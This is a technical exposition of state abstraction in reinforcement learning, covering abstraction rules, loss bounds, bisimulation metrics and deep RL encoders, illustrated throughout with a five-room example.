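Under a\*-irrelevance, the model can assign incorrect values to inferior actions. Leaving is worth 1 in A and B and 5 in D. If the three rooms have equal weights, leaving is worth 7/3 in their merged class, which is incorrect for all of them. But the error cannot make leaving look better than opening. In the abstract MDP, the value of an action is the weighted average of its Q\* values in the members of the class. The shared optimal action has the same Q\* value in every member, so its average is exact. Any other action is worth no more than the optimal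 one in each member, so its average cannot be higher. The best value in every class is therefore still V\*, and the proof for Q\*-irrelevance still works with averages in place of shared values. An action that is inferior in some members can tie with the optimal one only if all of those members have zero weight.

For Q-learning, Walsh and colleagues give the stronger guarantee that under the first three rules, the estimates converge and yield an optimal policy. The agent's visits now determine the weights, but under Q\*-irrelevance the weights do not affect the final values. Once the estimates for later classes are correct, the average target of an update is the same Q\* value for every member of a class.

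Before that point, an update in one state can worsen the estimate for others in its class. Suppose an agent has opened in B often enough to estimate the value of opening in the merged class at 9. It can use this estimate in A even if it has never been there. But if it then opens in A while its estimate for C is only 5, the update target is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. With a learning rate of 0.5, the shared estimate drops to 6.75, which is wrong for B as well. The estimate recovers as the agent learns the value of C.

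Under a\*-irrelevance, Q-learning may not converge. An agent's estimate of the value of leaving will be close to 5 if it visits D often and close to 1 if it spends its time in A and B. If the agent's behaviour keeps changing, the average it is trying to learn can keep changing too. Walsh and colleagues report that the estimates converge if the behaviour is fixed, and that the action with the highest estimate is optimal in either case.

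Hutter suggests these results may help explain why Q-learning often works in environments that violate the Markov assumption. Under weak statistical conditions, an agent that counts how often each class follows another obtains the transition probabilities of some weighted abstract MDP. If Q\* is constant within each class, the weights don't matter. Hutter expects Q-learning to converge under similar conditions, but says the explanation needs further investigation.

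### Why a shared optimal action is not enough

A small MDP shows how π\*-irrelevance can fail. In state S, the action "left" gives a reward of 0 and leads to state U, while "right" gives 1 and leads to state W. "Left" gives 10 in U and 0 in W, and "right" gives −1 in both. Every action in U or W ends the episode. The discount factor is again 0.9.

Left is the best action in both U and W, so π\*-irrelevance allows them to merge. With equal weights, left in the merged class pays 5. The abstract MDP then gives the following values in S:

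Left: 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5

Right: 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5

The agent goes right and arrives in W, where it can collect at most 0. It earns 1 in total, whereas going left would have earned 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Changing the weights for U and W would not help, because both actions in S lead to the same class. The model therefore assigns both actions the same future value, and the agent chooses the one with the higher immediate reward. Even if the reward for going left in U were 1,000, the agent would still go right in S and get 1 instead of 900. π\*-irrelevance alone therefore puts no limit on the loss.

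A finer partition does not always lead to a better policy. In this example, separating S from the other two states leads to a worse policy than merging all three. Left is also the best action in S, so π\*-irrelevance allows all three states to share a class. With equal weights, the average reward in that class is 10/3 for left and −1/3 for right, and either action keeps the agent in the class with probability 1/3. So the agent correctly goes left everywhere.

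Jong and Stone use a similar example with four states and cite McCallum for the general point that distinctions sufficient to represent an optimal policy may not be sufficient to learn it. In the example above, "go left" is easy to represent with U and W merged, but an agent that learns values will not find it from S. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search may still work. Policy search can compare whole policies by the rewards they actually earn, so an agent that tried going left in every state would discover that this earns 9 from S.

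Hutter's counterexample has a different cause, and it works even with γ = 0, when only the immediate reward counts. There are two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, α and β. Action α gives a reward of 1/6 in state 0 and 1 in state 1, and always leads to state 0. Action β gives a reward of 0 in state 0 and 1/2 in state 1, and leads to either state with equal probability. In both states, α gives the higher reward. Hutter merges the states and weights them, for each action, by how often an agent would visit them if it always took that action. An agent that always takes α stays in state 0 and receives 1/6 per step, while one that always takes β spends half its time in each state and receives 1/4 per step on average. β therefore has the higher value in the merged model. If both actions had the same weights, α would have the higher value.

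Jong and Stone still found a use for π\*-irrelevance. They put each abstraction inside an option, an action that can last many steps. While the option runs, the agent learns to act without some of the variables. When the option ends, the agent counts the estimated value of the state it has reached, described with all its variables, toward the option's value. The agent can also choose ordinary actions. In the example above, it could learn one rule for U and W but still compare their different values when it chooses in S. If an abstraction is harmful, the agent learns not to select that option.

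They tested this on a taxi problem with 500 states, in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid has to pick up a passenger at one of four marked places and drive to another. Until the passenger is on board, the destination does not affect where the taxi should go, but it does affect the length of the later trip and therefore the state's value. π\*-irrelevance can therefore ignore the destination before pickup, while Q\*- and a\*-irrelevance generally cannot.

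To discover such abstractions, Jong and Stone ran Q-learning 25 times, for about 75,000 steps each, and used a statistical test to check whether a single action was optimal for every value of a variable. They needed several runs because in any one run, one action may look best when several are equally good. According to the test, the destination was irrelevant when the passenger was waiting in the upper left corner. When the passenger was in the taxi, the destination was relevant in all but four squares, where driving north was optimal for every destination. Some of the discovered abstractions were mistakes. One, shown in Jong and Stone's presentation of the work, ignores the taxi's vertical position in a whole column when the passenger is on board, which they attribute to an error in testing or classification.

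### States with nearly equal values

Exact Q\*-irrelevance is as sensitive to small differences as bisimulation. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, generated random MDPs with 100 states and found that no two states had exactly the same optimal action values, so the exact rule could not merge any of them. They therefore studied a version that allows states s and t to share a class if, for every action a,

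|Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(t, a)| ≤ ε

They proved that the best policy of the abstract MDP loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in value in any state of the original. Hutter had already derived the same bound with a three-step argument.

Let δ be the largest error in any of the abstract MDP's action values. Averaging over a class contributes at most ε to an error, and errors in the values of later states contribute at most γδ, so δ ≤ ε + γδ and therefore δ ≤ ε/(1 − γ). The abstract policy may choose an inferior action if that action's value is too high by up to δ and the best action's value is too low by up to δ. One such choice loses at most 2δ, which is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The agent may make a mistake of this size at every step, so the discounted losses add up to at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

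If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, no value exceeds 10 and the bound is 200ε. With ε = 0.001, the agent loses at most 0.2, or 2% of the largest possible value. With ε = 0.05, the bound is 10, which no loss could exceed anyway. In general, the bound is informative only when ε is below (1 − γ)/2, so the values must be closer when γ is larger.

The actual loss can be much smaller. In the five rooms, ε = 0.9 allows E to join A and B, because opening is worth 8.1 in E and 9 in the other two. With equal weights, opening in the merged class pays 3 on average and leads to C or back to the class with probability 1/3 each. Its value q satisfies

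q = 3 + 0.9 × (10/3 + q/3)

which gives q ≈ 8.57. This is too low for A and B and too high for E, but leaving is worth only 1, so the agent still opens and loses nothing. The bound allows a loss of 180.

Abel and colleagues also tested approximate merging on five small problems with γ = 0.95, where the bound is 800ε and becomes uninformative at ε = 0.025. They solved each problem first, then merged states greedily in random order. Merging reduced the number of states with no loss of performance in a ten-state chain and very little loss in a grid with hidden mines. It also shrank a 626-state version of the taxi problem without loss for ε between 0.02 and 0.025, but performance dropped sharply at larger ε. Abel and colleagues attribute this drop to all the reward depending on completing the trip, so an agent that loses a critical distinction may receive no reward. In the random MDPs, which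 had many near-optimal policies, performance fell more gradually.

They obtained a much weaker bound for approximate bisimulation, which allows rewards and transition probabilities to differ by up to ε:

2ε [1 + γ(|S| − 1)] / (1 − γ)³

Here |S| is the number of states. With 1,000 states and γ = 0.9, this bound is about 1.8 million times ε, compared with 200 times ε for approximate Q\*-irrelevance. The proof first works out how far the Q\* values of merged states can differ and then applies the Q\* bound. The number of states appears because many small differences in transition probabilities can add up to a large difference in value.

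Abel and colleagues considered two further rules that compare only the relative values of the actions. One converts the values in each state into Boltzmann probabilities, which are proportional to e raised to the power of Q\*(s, a). Adding the same amount to every action value in a state does not change these probabilities. A state with values 10 and 9 therefore has the same probabilities as one with values 0 and −1, and merging the two could cause the same failure as merging U and W. To obtain a guarantee, they also require the sums of the exponentials to be close. With ε = 0, equal probabilities and equal sums make the Q\* values equal, so the guarantee depends on information about magnitude that the probabilities leave out. Their proof for this rule also replaces eˣ with 1 + x, which is accurate only when x is small.

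### How many classes an agent needs

With approximate Q\*-irrelevance, we can bound the number of classes regardless of the size of the environment. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every Q\* value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). We can divide this range into intervals of width ε and merge all states whose values fall into the same interval for every action. Hutter calls this method "extreme state aggregation". Each action has at most 1/(ε(1 − γ)) + 1 intervals, so there are at most (1/(ε(1 − γ)) + 1)^|A| classes, where |A| is the number of actions.

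To keep the loss below a chosen limit ε′, we set ε = ε′(1 − γ)²/2. Substituting this and rounding up gives Hutter's bound:

number of classes ≤ (3 / (ε′(1 − γ)³))^|A|

The rounding is valid for ε′ up to 1/(1 − γ), and beyond that every policy meets the limit. The formula does not depend on the number of states in the environment. Hutter does not assume that this number is finite or that the environment has the Markov property. The bound holds even though he treats the agent's entire history of observations, actions and rewards as its situation, which means that no situation ever repeats.

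However, the bound on the number of classes can be enormous. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and a permitted loss of 0.1, which is 1% of the largest possible value, it is 30,000², or 900 million. With ten actions, it is about 6 × 10⁴⁴. If an environment has fewer states than the bound, the bound does not guarantee any reduction, although the actual number of classes may be far smaller.

An approximate form of a\*-irrelevance, which keeps only the best action and its approximate value, would require far fewer classes, since their number would grow linearly with the number of actions instead of exponentially. Hutter proved that the abstract MDP's optimal state values are then within 3ε/(1 − γ)² of the true ones, but he could not prove a similar bound on the loss from following its policy and left the question open in 2014. In the exact case, an action whose average value over a class equals the maximum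 must be optimal in every member with positive weight. If the average is only close to the maximum, the action could still be very bad in a member that the agent rarely visits.

Constructing these classes requires knowing Q\*, and an agent that knows Q\* can already act optimally. Abel and colleagues observe that this often defeats the purpose of exact abstraction. Walsh and colleagues solve some tasks first so that they can reuse the resulting abstractions in others. Hutter instead imagines an agent that starts with candidate abstractions and learns which one to use. If at least one candidate preserves Q\*, the agent can look for it without requiring the classes to have the Markov property.

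The agent cannot judge a candidate abstraction by checking whether its abstract MDP has a consistent solution, because every abstract MDP has one. If all five rooms share a class with equal weights, opening pays 5.6 on average and keeps the agent in the class with probability 0.4. The abstract Bellman equation q = 5.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 × q then has the solution 8.75, which is not the value of opening in any room. Hutter therefore proposes comparing each candidate with a finer abstraction. If the finer abstraction preserves Q\* and its optimal values are constant within each class of the coarser one, the coarser abstraction preserves Q\* too. Starting from five separate rooms, the agent could merge A with B, but the test would reject every further merger.

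## Bisimulation metrics: measuring how different two states are

An exact merging rule separates two states whether their rewards differ by 0.001 or by 1,000. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first appeared in 2004) replaced this yes-or-no test with a distance that is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar and grows gradually as their rewards or transition probabilities differ more. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) extended the idea to continuous state spaces.

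Bisimulation requires two states to match in their rewards and in where their actions lead. The bisimulation metric adds up the mismatch in both for each action and takes the largest total:

d(s, t) = max_a [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W_d(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) ]

P(· | s, a) is the probability distribution over next states after action a in state s, and W_d is the Wasserstein distance between two distributions. Ferns and colleagues scaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and typically weighted the two terms by 1 − γ and γ, so that no distance exceeds 1. Later papers usually use the weights 1 and γ, as above, which puts distances on the same scale as values.

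### The cost of moving probability

Ferns and colleagues explain the Wasserstein distance, which they call the Kantorovich metric, as a shipping problem. The first distribution gives the supply at each state and the second gives the demand. A shipping plan λ sets the amount of probability λ(x, y) to move from each state x to each state y, and moving one unit costs d(x, y). The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that uses all the supply and meets all the demand:

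W_d(P, Q) = min_λ Σ_x,y λ(x, y) d(x, y)

In the five-room example, B and C are at distance 1, because the reward for opening is 9 in one and 10 in the other. Suppose that opening always leads to C from one room, but from another it leads to C with probability 0.9 and to B with probability 0.1. The smallest change that turns the first distribution into the second keeps 0.9 of the probability at C and moves 0.1 to B, so the distance between the distributions is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If that 0.1 went to the terminal state instead, the distance would be 0.1 × 10 = 1, because C is at distance 10 from the terminal state.

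Moving probability between bisimilar states adds nothing to the distance between two distributions, so the distance can be zero even if the distributions have no state in common. In the earlier variant where the wall keeps its colour and opening in blue C gives a reward of 10.001, the distance between the two colours of A is only 0.0009, although exact bisimulation separates them.

### Why the distances are unique

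Like Q\*, the distance d appears on both sides of its own equation. We can solve for d iteratively, as in value iteration, starting with a distance of zero for every pair of states.

Suppose two guesses at the distances differ by at most δ for any pair of states. Every plan moves one unit of probability in total, so switching from one guess to the other changes the average distance it moves that probability by at most δ. The smallest average over all plans therefore also changes by at most δ, and the discount factor reduces this to γδ. The rewards do not depend on the guess, and taking the maximum over actions cannot widen the gap. Each round therefore multiplies the largest disagreement by at most γ. There cannot be two solutions, because a round would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together.

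*MICo* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2021) credits this argument to a 2011 paper by Ferns and co-authors. The original proof instead showed that distances starting from zero can only grow from round to round and approach the smallest solution.

*A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) bounds the error after n rounds by γⁿR̄/(1 − γ), provided that rewards for the same action never differ by more than R̄. With R̄ = 10 and γ = 0.9, 88 rounds guarantee an error below 0.01. The five rooms need only two rounds, because every episode ends within two steps. The first round gives A and B a distance of 9, and the second raises it to 18.

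### Close states have similar values

Ferns and colleagues proved that the optimal values of two states differ by no more than their distance:

|V\*(s) − V\*(t)| ≤ d(s, t)

We can prove this by following value iteration from V₀ = 0. The inequality holds for V₀, since no distance is negative. Now suppose that |Vₙ(x) − Vₙ(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for all pairs of states. Take any states s and t and any action a, and let λ be the cheapest plan between their next-state distributions. Then

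|Σ_x P(x | s, a) Vₙ(x) − Σ_y P(y | t, a) Vₙ(y)|

= |Σ_x,y λ(x, y) [Vₙ(x) − Vₙ(y)]|

≤ Σ_x,y λ(x, y) d(x, y)

= W_d(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a))

The first equality holds because the amounts the plan moves out of each x and into each y add up to the two distributions. If we multiply by γ and add the difference in immediate reward, the next estimates of a's value in s and t differ by at most d(s, t). This holds for every action, so the best values also differ by at most d(s, t). By induction, the inequality holds for every Vₙ, and therefore for V\*.

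The same steps show that |Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(t, a)| ≤ d(s, t) for every action a. States within ε of each other therefore satisfy approximate Q\*-irrelevance, and merging them loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in value. Unlike the earlier bound for approximate bisimulation, this one does not contain the number of states, because the metric weights each difference in probability by the distance between the destination states.

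### Distances in the five rooms

| States | Distance | Difference in V\* | Source of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red A, blue A | 0 | 0 | none: rewards and next states match |
| A, E | 0.9 | 0.9 | opening leads to C or B, which are 1 apart |
| B, C | 1 | 1 | opening pays 9 or 10 |
| B, D | 4 | 0 | leaving pays 1 or 5 |
| A, B | 18 | 0 | opening pays 0 or 9, then leads to C or to the end |

The bound is tight for A and E, whose values are 9 and 8.1. It is useless for A and B because it allows their values to differ by up to 18, even though no value in the example exceeds 10.

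Opening in A gives an immediate reward 9 lower than opening in B but leads to C instead of the terminal state, and these two differences cancel in Q\*. The metric adds their absolute values, which gives a distance of 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18. This is the largest distance the triangle inequality allows, because A and B are each at distance 9 from the terminal state. States with identical Q\* values can therefore be far apart in this metric, although states that are close in it must have similar values.

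To form classes with the metric, one can choose a few seed states and group every state within ε of a seed. Ferns and colleagues tried this on a five-by-five grid with discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. They also tested a simpler measure that treats all non-bisimilar next states as equally far apart. Their program computed this measure 100 to 10,000 times faster than the metric, but at high discount factors, increasing ε caused an abrupt change from merging no states to merging all of them.

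The five rooms show why. With rewards and weights rescaled so that distances lie between 0 and 1, the bisimulation metric puts A and E 0.009 apart and A and B 0.18 apart. Under the measure that is easier to compute, these distances are 0.9 and 0.99. That measure treats C and B as a complete mismatch, although the two rooms differ by only 1 in a single reward, so a threshold loose enough to merge A with E merges almost everything else.

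### Comparing states under one policy

Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, calls the metric pessimistic because the largest difference may come from an action that no sensible agent would take. B and D are 4 apart only because of what the agent would receive for leaving. In Castro's example, an agent can earn K at every step from either of two states, but must take action a in one and action b in the other. With γ = 0.9, both states are worth 10K, yet the distance between them is also 10K, which can be arbitrarily large because K can be.

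Taylor, Precup and Panangaden had addressed the second problem with a "lax" metric, which compares each action with the most similar action in the other state, much as a homomorphism translates actions. This metric gives Castro's two states a distance of zero. In the five rooms, it reduces the distance between A and B only from 18 to 10. The closest match for opening in A is now leaving in B, but their rewards still differ by 1 and their next states are still 10 apart.

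Castro's alternative compares only what happens under a chosen policy π:

d^π(s, t) = |R^π(s) − R^π(t)| + γ W_dπ(P^π(· | s), P^π(· | t))

R^π and P^π are the expected reward and the next-state distribution when π chooses the action, and W_dπ is the Wasserstein distance with d^π as the distance between states. For an agent that always opens, B and D are at distance 0, since opening in either state gives a reward of 9 and ends the episode. A and B are still 18 apart, because the on-policy metric also adds up reward differences that cancel out in the total reward.

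Replacing the best action with π's action in the earlier proof shows that |V^π(s) − V^π(t)| ≤ d^π(s, t). The original metric does not guarantee this bound. Red B and blue B are bisimilar, but under a policy that opens in red rooms and leaves in blue ones, their values are 9 and 1. Their on-policy distance is 8.

The on-policy distances change whenever the policy does. For an agent that always leaves, A, B, C and E are all at distance 0 and D is 4 away from each. These distances don't reflect the rewards for opening. In *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point to the extreme case of an agent that has not yet found any reward. No on-policy distance can exceed the largest difference between states in the policy's expected reward, divided by 1 − γ. For this agent the bound is zero, so all states are at distance 0. The original metric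 would still separate them if some untried action led to a reward.

Unlike the original metric, the on-policy metric does not compare actions by name. Castro presents this as an advantage, but it also means that two states at distance 0 may not share an optimal action. Suppose we add a room H in which opening gives a reward of 1, leaving gives a reward of 9, and both end the episode. An optimal agent opens in B and leaves in H. Under its policy the on-policy distance between the two rooms is 0, yet an agent that merged them could not act optimally in both. Under the original metric, the distance between them is 8.

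### Replacing the cheapest plan with independent samples

On-policy distances still require a solution to the shipping problem for every pair of states. Castro and colleagues avoid it with MICo, short for "Matching under Independent Couplings". They draw a next state from each of the two states independently and average the distance between the results:

U^π(s, t) = |R^π(s) − R^π(t)| + γ Σ_s′,t′ P^π(s′ | s) P^π(t′ | t) U^π(s′, t′)

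This has the form of a Bellman equation for a fixed policy, except that its states are pairs of states and its reward is the difference between their rewards. An agent can therefore learn the solution from experience with an update similar to Q-learning. After observing one transition from s to s′ and another from t to t′, the agent moves its estimate of U(s, t) towards the observed difference in reward plus γU(s′, t′). Castro and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to U^π under standard conditions if rewards depend only on the state.

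The restriction on rewards is necessary. Suppose an agent in B opens or leaves with equal probability, and so receives a reward of 9 or 1. Its expected reward is 5, so B is at distance 0 from itself. But the rewards from two separate visits differ by 8 half of the time, so the average observed difference is 4.

In the five rooms, MICo gives the same distances as the on-policy metric for an agent that always opens. The two differ when chance affects later rewards. Suppose we add a room G in which opening earns no reward and leads to B or C with equal probability. The Wasserstein distance between G's next-state distribution and itself is zero, because the optimal transport plan moves no probability. MICo instead compares two independent draws, which land in different rooms half of the time, and B and C are 1 apart. The MICo distance from G to itself is therefore 0.9 × ½ × 1 = 0.45.

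A state is at distance zero from itself exactly when two independent runs from it cannot reach states with different expected rewards. Castro and colleagues say that everything that follows from the state must be deterministic, which is too strong. The wall colour in the next room is random after the agent opens in A, but A's distance from itself is zero because the colour never affects a reward.

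Because MICo allows positive self-distances, it can also assign a positive distance to states that differ only in irrelevant details. Red G and blue G, for example, are bisimilar but 0.45 apart. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) call a part of the observation a distractor if it affects neither the reward nor the part of the state on which reward depends. They show that the original metric always gives a distance of zero to observations that differ only in a distractor. The on-policy metric does so if the policy also ignores the distractor, while MICo generally does not.

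The value bound still holds for MICo. Drawing the next states independently is one valid shipping plan, and the on-policy metric uses the plan with the smallest average distance, so MICo distances are never smaller than on-policy distances. To remove the self-distances, Castro and colleagues subtract half of U(s, s) and half of U(t, t) from U(s, t). This makes the distance between red G and blue G zero again, but the reduced distance can be smaller than the difference in values. In their counterexample, one state gives a reward of 1 and then has an even chance of repeating or moving to a second state, where the reward is always 0. With γ = 0.9, the values differ by about 1.8 and the reduced distance is about 1.29. On randomly generated MDPs, the reduced distance was on average still larger than the difference in values, and closer to it than either MICo or the on-policy metric.

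### What it takes to compute the distances

A table of distances between |S| states has |S|² entries. Castro and colleagues estimate that solving each shipping problem takes time proportional to about |S|³ in practice. The original metric requires solving one for every pair of states and every action, so each round of the iteration takes time proportional to |A| × |S|⁵. The on-policy metric removes the factor |A|, and MICo reduces the remaining |S|⁵ to |S|⁴. With 1,000 states and ten actions, the three metrics take 10¹⁶, 10¹⁵ and 10¹² steps per round, ignoring constant factors.

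If transitions are deterministic, each distribution consists of a single state, so there is no shipping problem to solve. Castro uses this to learn the original metric from samples. The agent starts with every estimate at zero and compares the same action in two states. It adds the observed difference in reward to γ times the estimated distance between the next states, and if the sum is larger than its estimate for the pair, it raises the estimate to that value. If it keeps sampling every pair and action, the estimates converge to the true distances. The method does not work for random transitions because estimates never decrease, so a single unlucky comparison between red G and blue G could permanently raise their estimate to 0.9.

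When transitions are random, an agent can estimate the next-state distributions from experience and compute the Wasserstein distance between the estimates. The result is biased, since two finite samples from the same distribution will usually differ, but the error is often small. With 1,000 samples each from red G and blue G, the estimated distance would be about 0.016 on average. Exact bisimulation, applied to the same data, would nearly always treat the two states as different.

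*Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (2024) gives another way to learn from samples. It computes the distance between two Markov chains by solving a single optimal transport problem over whole trajectories, which must be paired step by step without using information about either chain's future. This condition matters in the earlier example of two states that give every reward sequence the same probability but differ in when the outcome is decided. Suppose the third reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and a coin toss decides it during the first step from one state and during the second step from the other. If the pairing could use future information, we could match every trajectory with an identical one, and the distance would be zero. Under the condition, the third rewards differ half of the time, so the distance is 0.9² × ½ = 0.405.

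This formulation leads to a faster algorithm for known chains. *Distances for Markov chains from sample streams* (2025) introduced SOMCOT, which estimates the distance from observed transitions without first estimating the transition probabilities. *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (Calo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for how the distance changes with one chain's parameters, so a program can fit a small model to a large process by reducing the distance between them step by step. These methods compare Markov chains, so in an MDP they apply to the on-policy metric.

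*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) proves that the original bisimulation metric equals the optimal value of a robust MDP, a decision problem in which an adversary picks the transition probabilities from an allowed set. Each state of this problem is a pair of states from the original MDP. The agent picks actions that expose differences in reward, and the adversary picks shipping plans that keep those differences small.

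Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026) use a similar game to remove the need for discounting (*Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*). With γ = 1, the argument for a unique solution fails. If X and Y both give a reward of 1 and lead to each other, the equation becomes d(X, Y) = d(Y, X), which any number satisfies. They instead define the distance as the value of the game. X and Y then have a distance of 0, since their rewards never differ. But a state that gives a reward of 1 forever is infinitely far from one that gives 0 forever, and much of the paper is about when distances stay finite.

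### Comparing states in different environments

Tao and colleagues apply the metric to states from two different MDPs with the same actions, using each state's rewards and transitions from its own MDP. The distance is again at least the difference in optimal values. Suppose that in a second version of the five rooms, opening in A leads to B instead of C one time in ten. The two versions of A are then 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09 apart, which equals the difference between their optimal values, 9 and 8.91.

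For two MDPs with the same states, Tao and colleagues also give a bound that can be computed without iteration from the differences in rewards and transition probabilities. This bound can be very loose. In the example it allows a distance of 90, because it is calculated as if any misplaced probability could end up at the largest possible distance.

Tao and colleagues also prove a triangle inequality across MDPs. If one MDP is the real environment, a second is a learned model and a third is a smaller model with merged states, the distance from the first to the third is at most the distance from the first to the second plus the distance from the second to the third. They also bound the loss when an agent transfers a policy from one environment to another. The bound is a weighted sum of the distance between the environments and the policy's loss in the first. An earlier bound by Castro and Precup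 covered only policies that were optimal in the environment where the agent learned them.

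## Training neural networks to ignore what does not affect reward

An agent that sees through a camera rarely receives the same image twice, so it cannot keep a table of distances between states. It has to learn from stored experience which images to treat alike, and apply what it learned to new images. In deep reinforcement learning, agents do this with an encoder, the part of a neural network that turns an observation into an internal vector. The agent computes its values and actions from this vector, so it cannot use anything the encoder leaves out. An encoder merges two observations if it gives them the same vector, and nearly merges them if their vectors are close.

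Training adjusts a network to reduce a loss, a number that measures its errors. An ordinary agent's loss concerns only its values and actions. Researchers add other losses to make an encoder approximate bisimulation.

### Predicting the reward and the next vector

Gelada and co-authors introduced DeepMDP in 2019. Luo and colleagues describe its two extra losses. Suppose an agent sees observation x, takes action a, receives reward r and then sees x′. If φ is the encoder, the losses for this step are

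Reward prediction: (R̂(φ(x), a) − r)²

Self-prediction: −log P̂(φ(x′) | φ(x), a)

R̂ and P̂ are small networks that take the present vector and the action as input. R̂ predicts the reward, and P̂ predicts a probability distribution over the next vector. The self-prediction loss is small when P̂ assigns high probability to the vector that followed. Training treats that next vector, φ(x′), as a fixed target, so this loss changes the encoder only through the present vector. The agent does not use the predictions to plan.

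If both predictions are exactly right, observations with the same vector have the same expected reward and the same chances of reaching each next vector, so the encoder defines a bisimulation. Predicting the reward alone would not be enough. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of CartPole, a standard task in which a moving cart balances a pole. The immediate reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but future rewards also depend on how fast both are moving. Predicting the next position and angle requires those speeds, so self-prediction makes the encoder more likely to keep them.

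Zhang and colleagues also bound the error in the action values that result from imperfect predictions. For a policy π, the true value Qπ and the value Q̄π in the learned model differ by at most

(J_R + γ L J_D) / (1 − γ)

J_R is the largest error in predicted reward, J_D is the largest Wasserstein distance between the predicted and actual distributions of the next vector, and L limits how fast values can change as the vector changes. If γ = 0.99, L = 1 and both errors are 0.01, the bound is about 2. For comparison, rewards of up to 1 allow values of up to 100. However, the bound depends on the largest errors over all observations, and training reduces only the average error on stored observations.

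Neither loss requires the encoder to discard anything. An encoder that copied the whole image could satisfy both conditions, just as the partition that merges nothing is always a bisimulation. Whether the encoder drops a distractor therefore depends on what helps prediction during training. In the five-room example, the present wall colour doesn't help predict the next one, so keeping it doesn't reduce the self-prediction loss. If the wall showed a film and the vectors already contained part of it, keeping the present frame would make the next vector easier to predict.

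### Turning a distance into a training target

An encoder that reproduces a bisimulation metric meets a stronger condition, because bisimilar states are at distance zero and so must get the same vector. Zhang, McAllister and co-authors applied this idea in Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), published in 2021, using the on-policy version of the metric.

DBC draws two steps at random from the agent's stored experience and compares their rewards. For each step, a learned transition model predicts the next vector as a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ in each component. DBC compares the two predictions with the 2-Wasserstein distance, a variant based on squared distances. For these Gaussians, it has a simple formula, which avoids solving a shipping problem:

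W₂ = √(‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + ‖σ₁ − σ₂‖²)

The reward difference plus γ times W₂ is the target, and training moves the distance between the two present vectors towards it. As Luo and colleagues write it, the loss is

( ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₁ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ W₂ )²

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between components. As in self-prediction, the target stays fixed during each adjustment.

Suppose an agent in the five rooms always opens, and its encoder produces a single number. Partway through training, the encoder gives 3 for red A, 8 for red B, 11 for red C, 9 for blue C and 0 for the terminal state. DBC draws one step from red A and one from red B, whose rewards differ by 9. From red A, the agent reaches red C or blue C with equal probability, so the model predicts a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. From red B, the model predicts a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0. W₂ is √(10²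 + 1²) ≈ 10.05, and the target distance is 9 + 0.9 × 10.05 ≈ 18.04. The encoder's numbers for red A and red B differ by 5, so training moves them further apart. If DBC draws red A and blue A instead, the rewards and predictions match, so the target is 0 and training moves their numbers closer together.

A perfect encoder for this small example outputs −9 for A, −8.1 for E, 0 for the terminal state, 9 for B and D, and 10 for C, whatever the colour of the wall. The difference between any two of these numbers equals the on-policy distance between their states. The encoder merges B with D, so an agent that relied on it could not learn separate values for leaving B and leaving D. In DBC, the agent's loss also trains the encoder and can restore such distinctions.

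Luo and colleagues found that DBC's published code replaces the absolute differences in its formula with a Huber distance, which takes half the square of any difference below 1. A reward difference of 0.1 therefore counts as only 0.005.

The DBC paper presents the method as a way to ignore distractors. Its experiments placed simulated robots in front of grey-scale natural videos and tested the trained agents with videos they had not seen. Luo and colleagues object that this kind of evaluation, which later papers also used, judges the encoder mainly by how much reward the agent earns. DBC also includes both DeepMDP losses, so a higher reward does not show that the bisimulation metric was responsible.

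### Four later versions

DBC's successors each changed part of this procedure. Luo and colleagues compared five metric methods with DeepMDP and with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard model-free agent in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their values. The table shows the versions they tested and how long each takes to update its networks on an image-based task.

| Method | How it compares next states | Distance between vectors | Added losses other than the metric | Update time (SAC = 1) |
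|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | – | – | none | 1.00 |
| DeepMDP | – | – | reward and self-prediction | 1.44 |
| DBC | predicted Gaussians | Huber | reward and self-prediction | 2.03 |
| DBC-normed | predicted Gaussians | Huber, with a cap on vector length | reward and self-prediction | 2.12 |
| MICo | stored next observations | angle and vector lengths | none | 1.53 |
| RAP | predicted Gaussians | angle and vector lengths | reward and self-prediction | 2.20 |
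| SimSR | samples from a learned model | cosine | self-prediction | 1.75 |

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) developed DBC-normed. On-policy distances cannot exceed the largest difference in rewards divided by 1 − γ, so DBC-normed limits the length of every vector to half that amount.

RAP, by Chen and Pan (2022), corrects the error that arises when rewards vary by chance. In the earlier example, an agent receives 9 or 1 in B with equal probability, so two sampled rewards differ by 4 on average, although the distance should be 0. RAP averages the squared difference to get 32, subtracts the variances of the two rewards, which are 16 each, and takes the square root to get 0.

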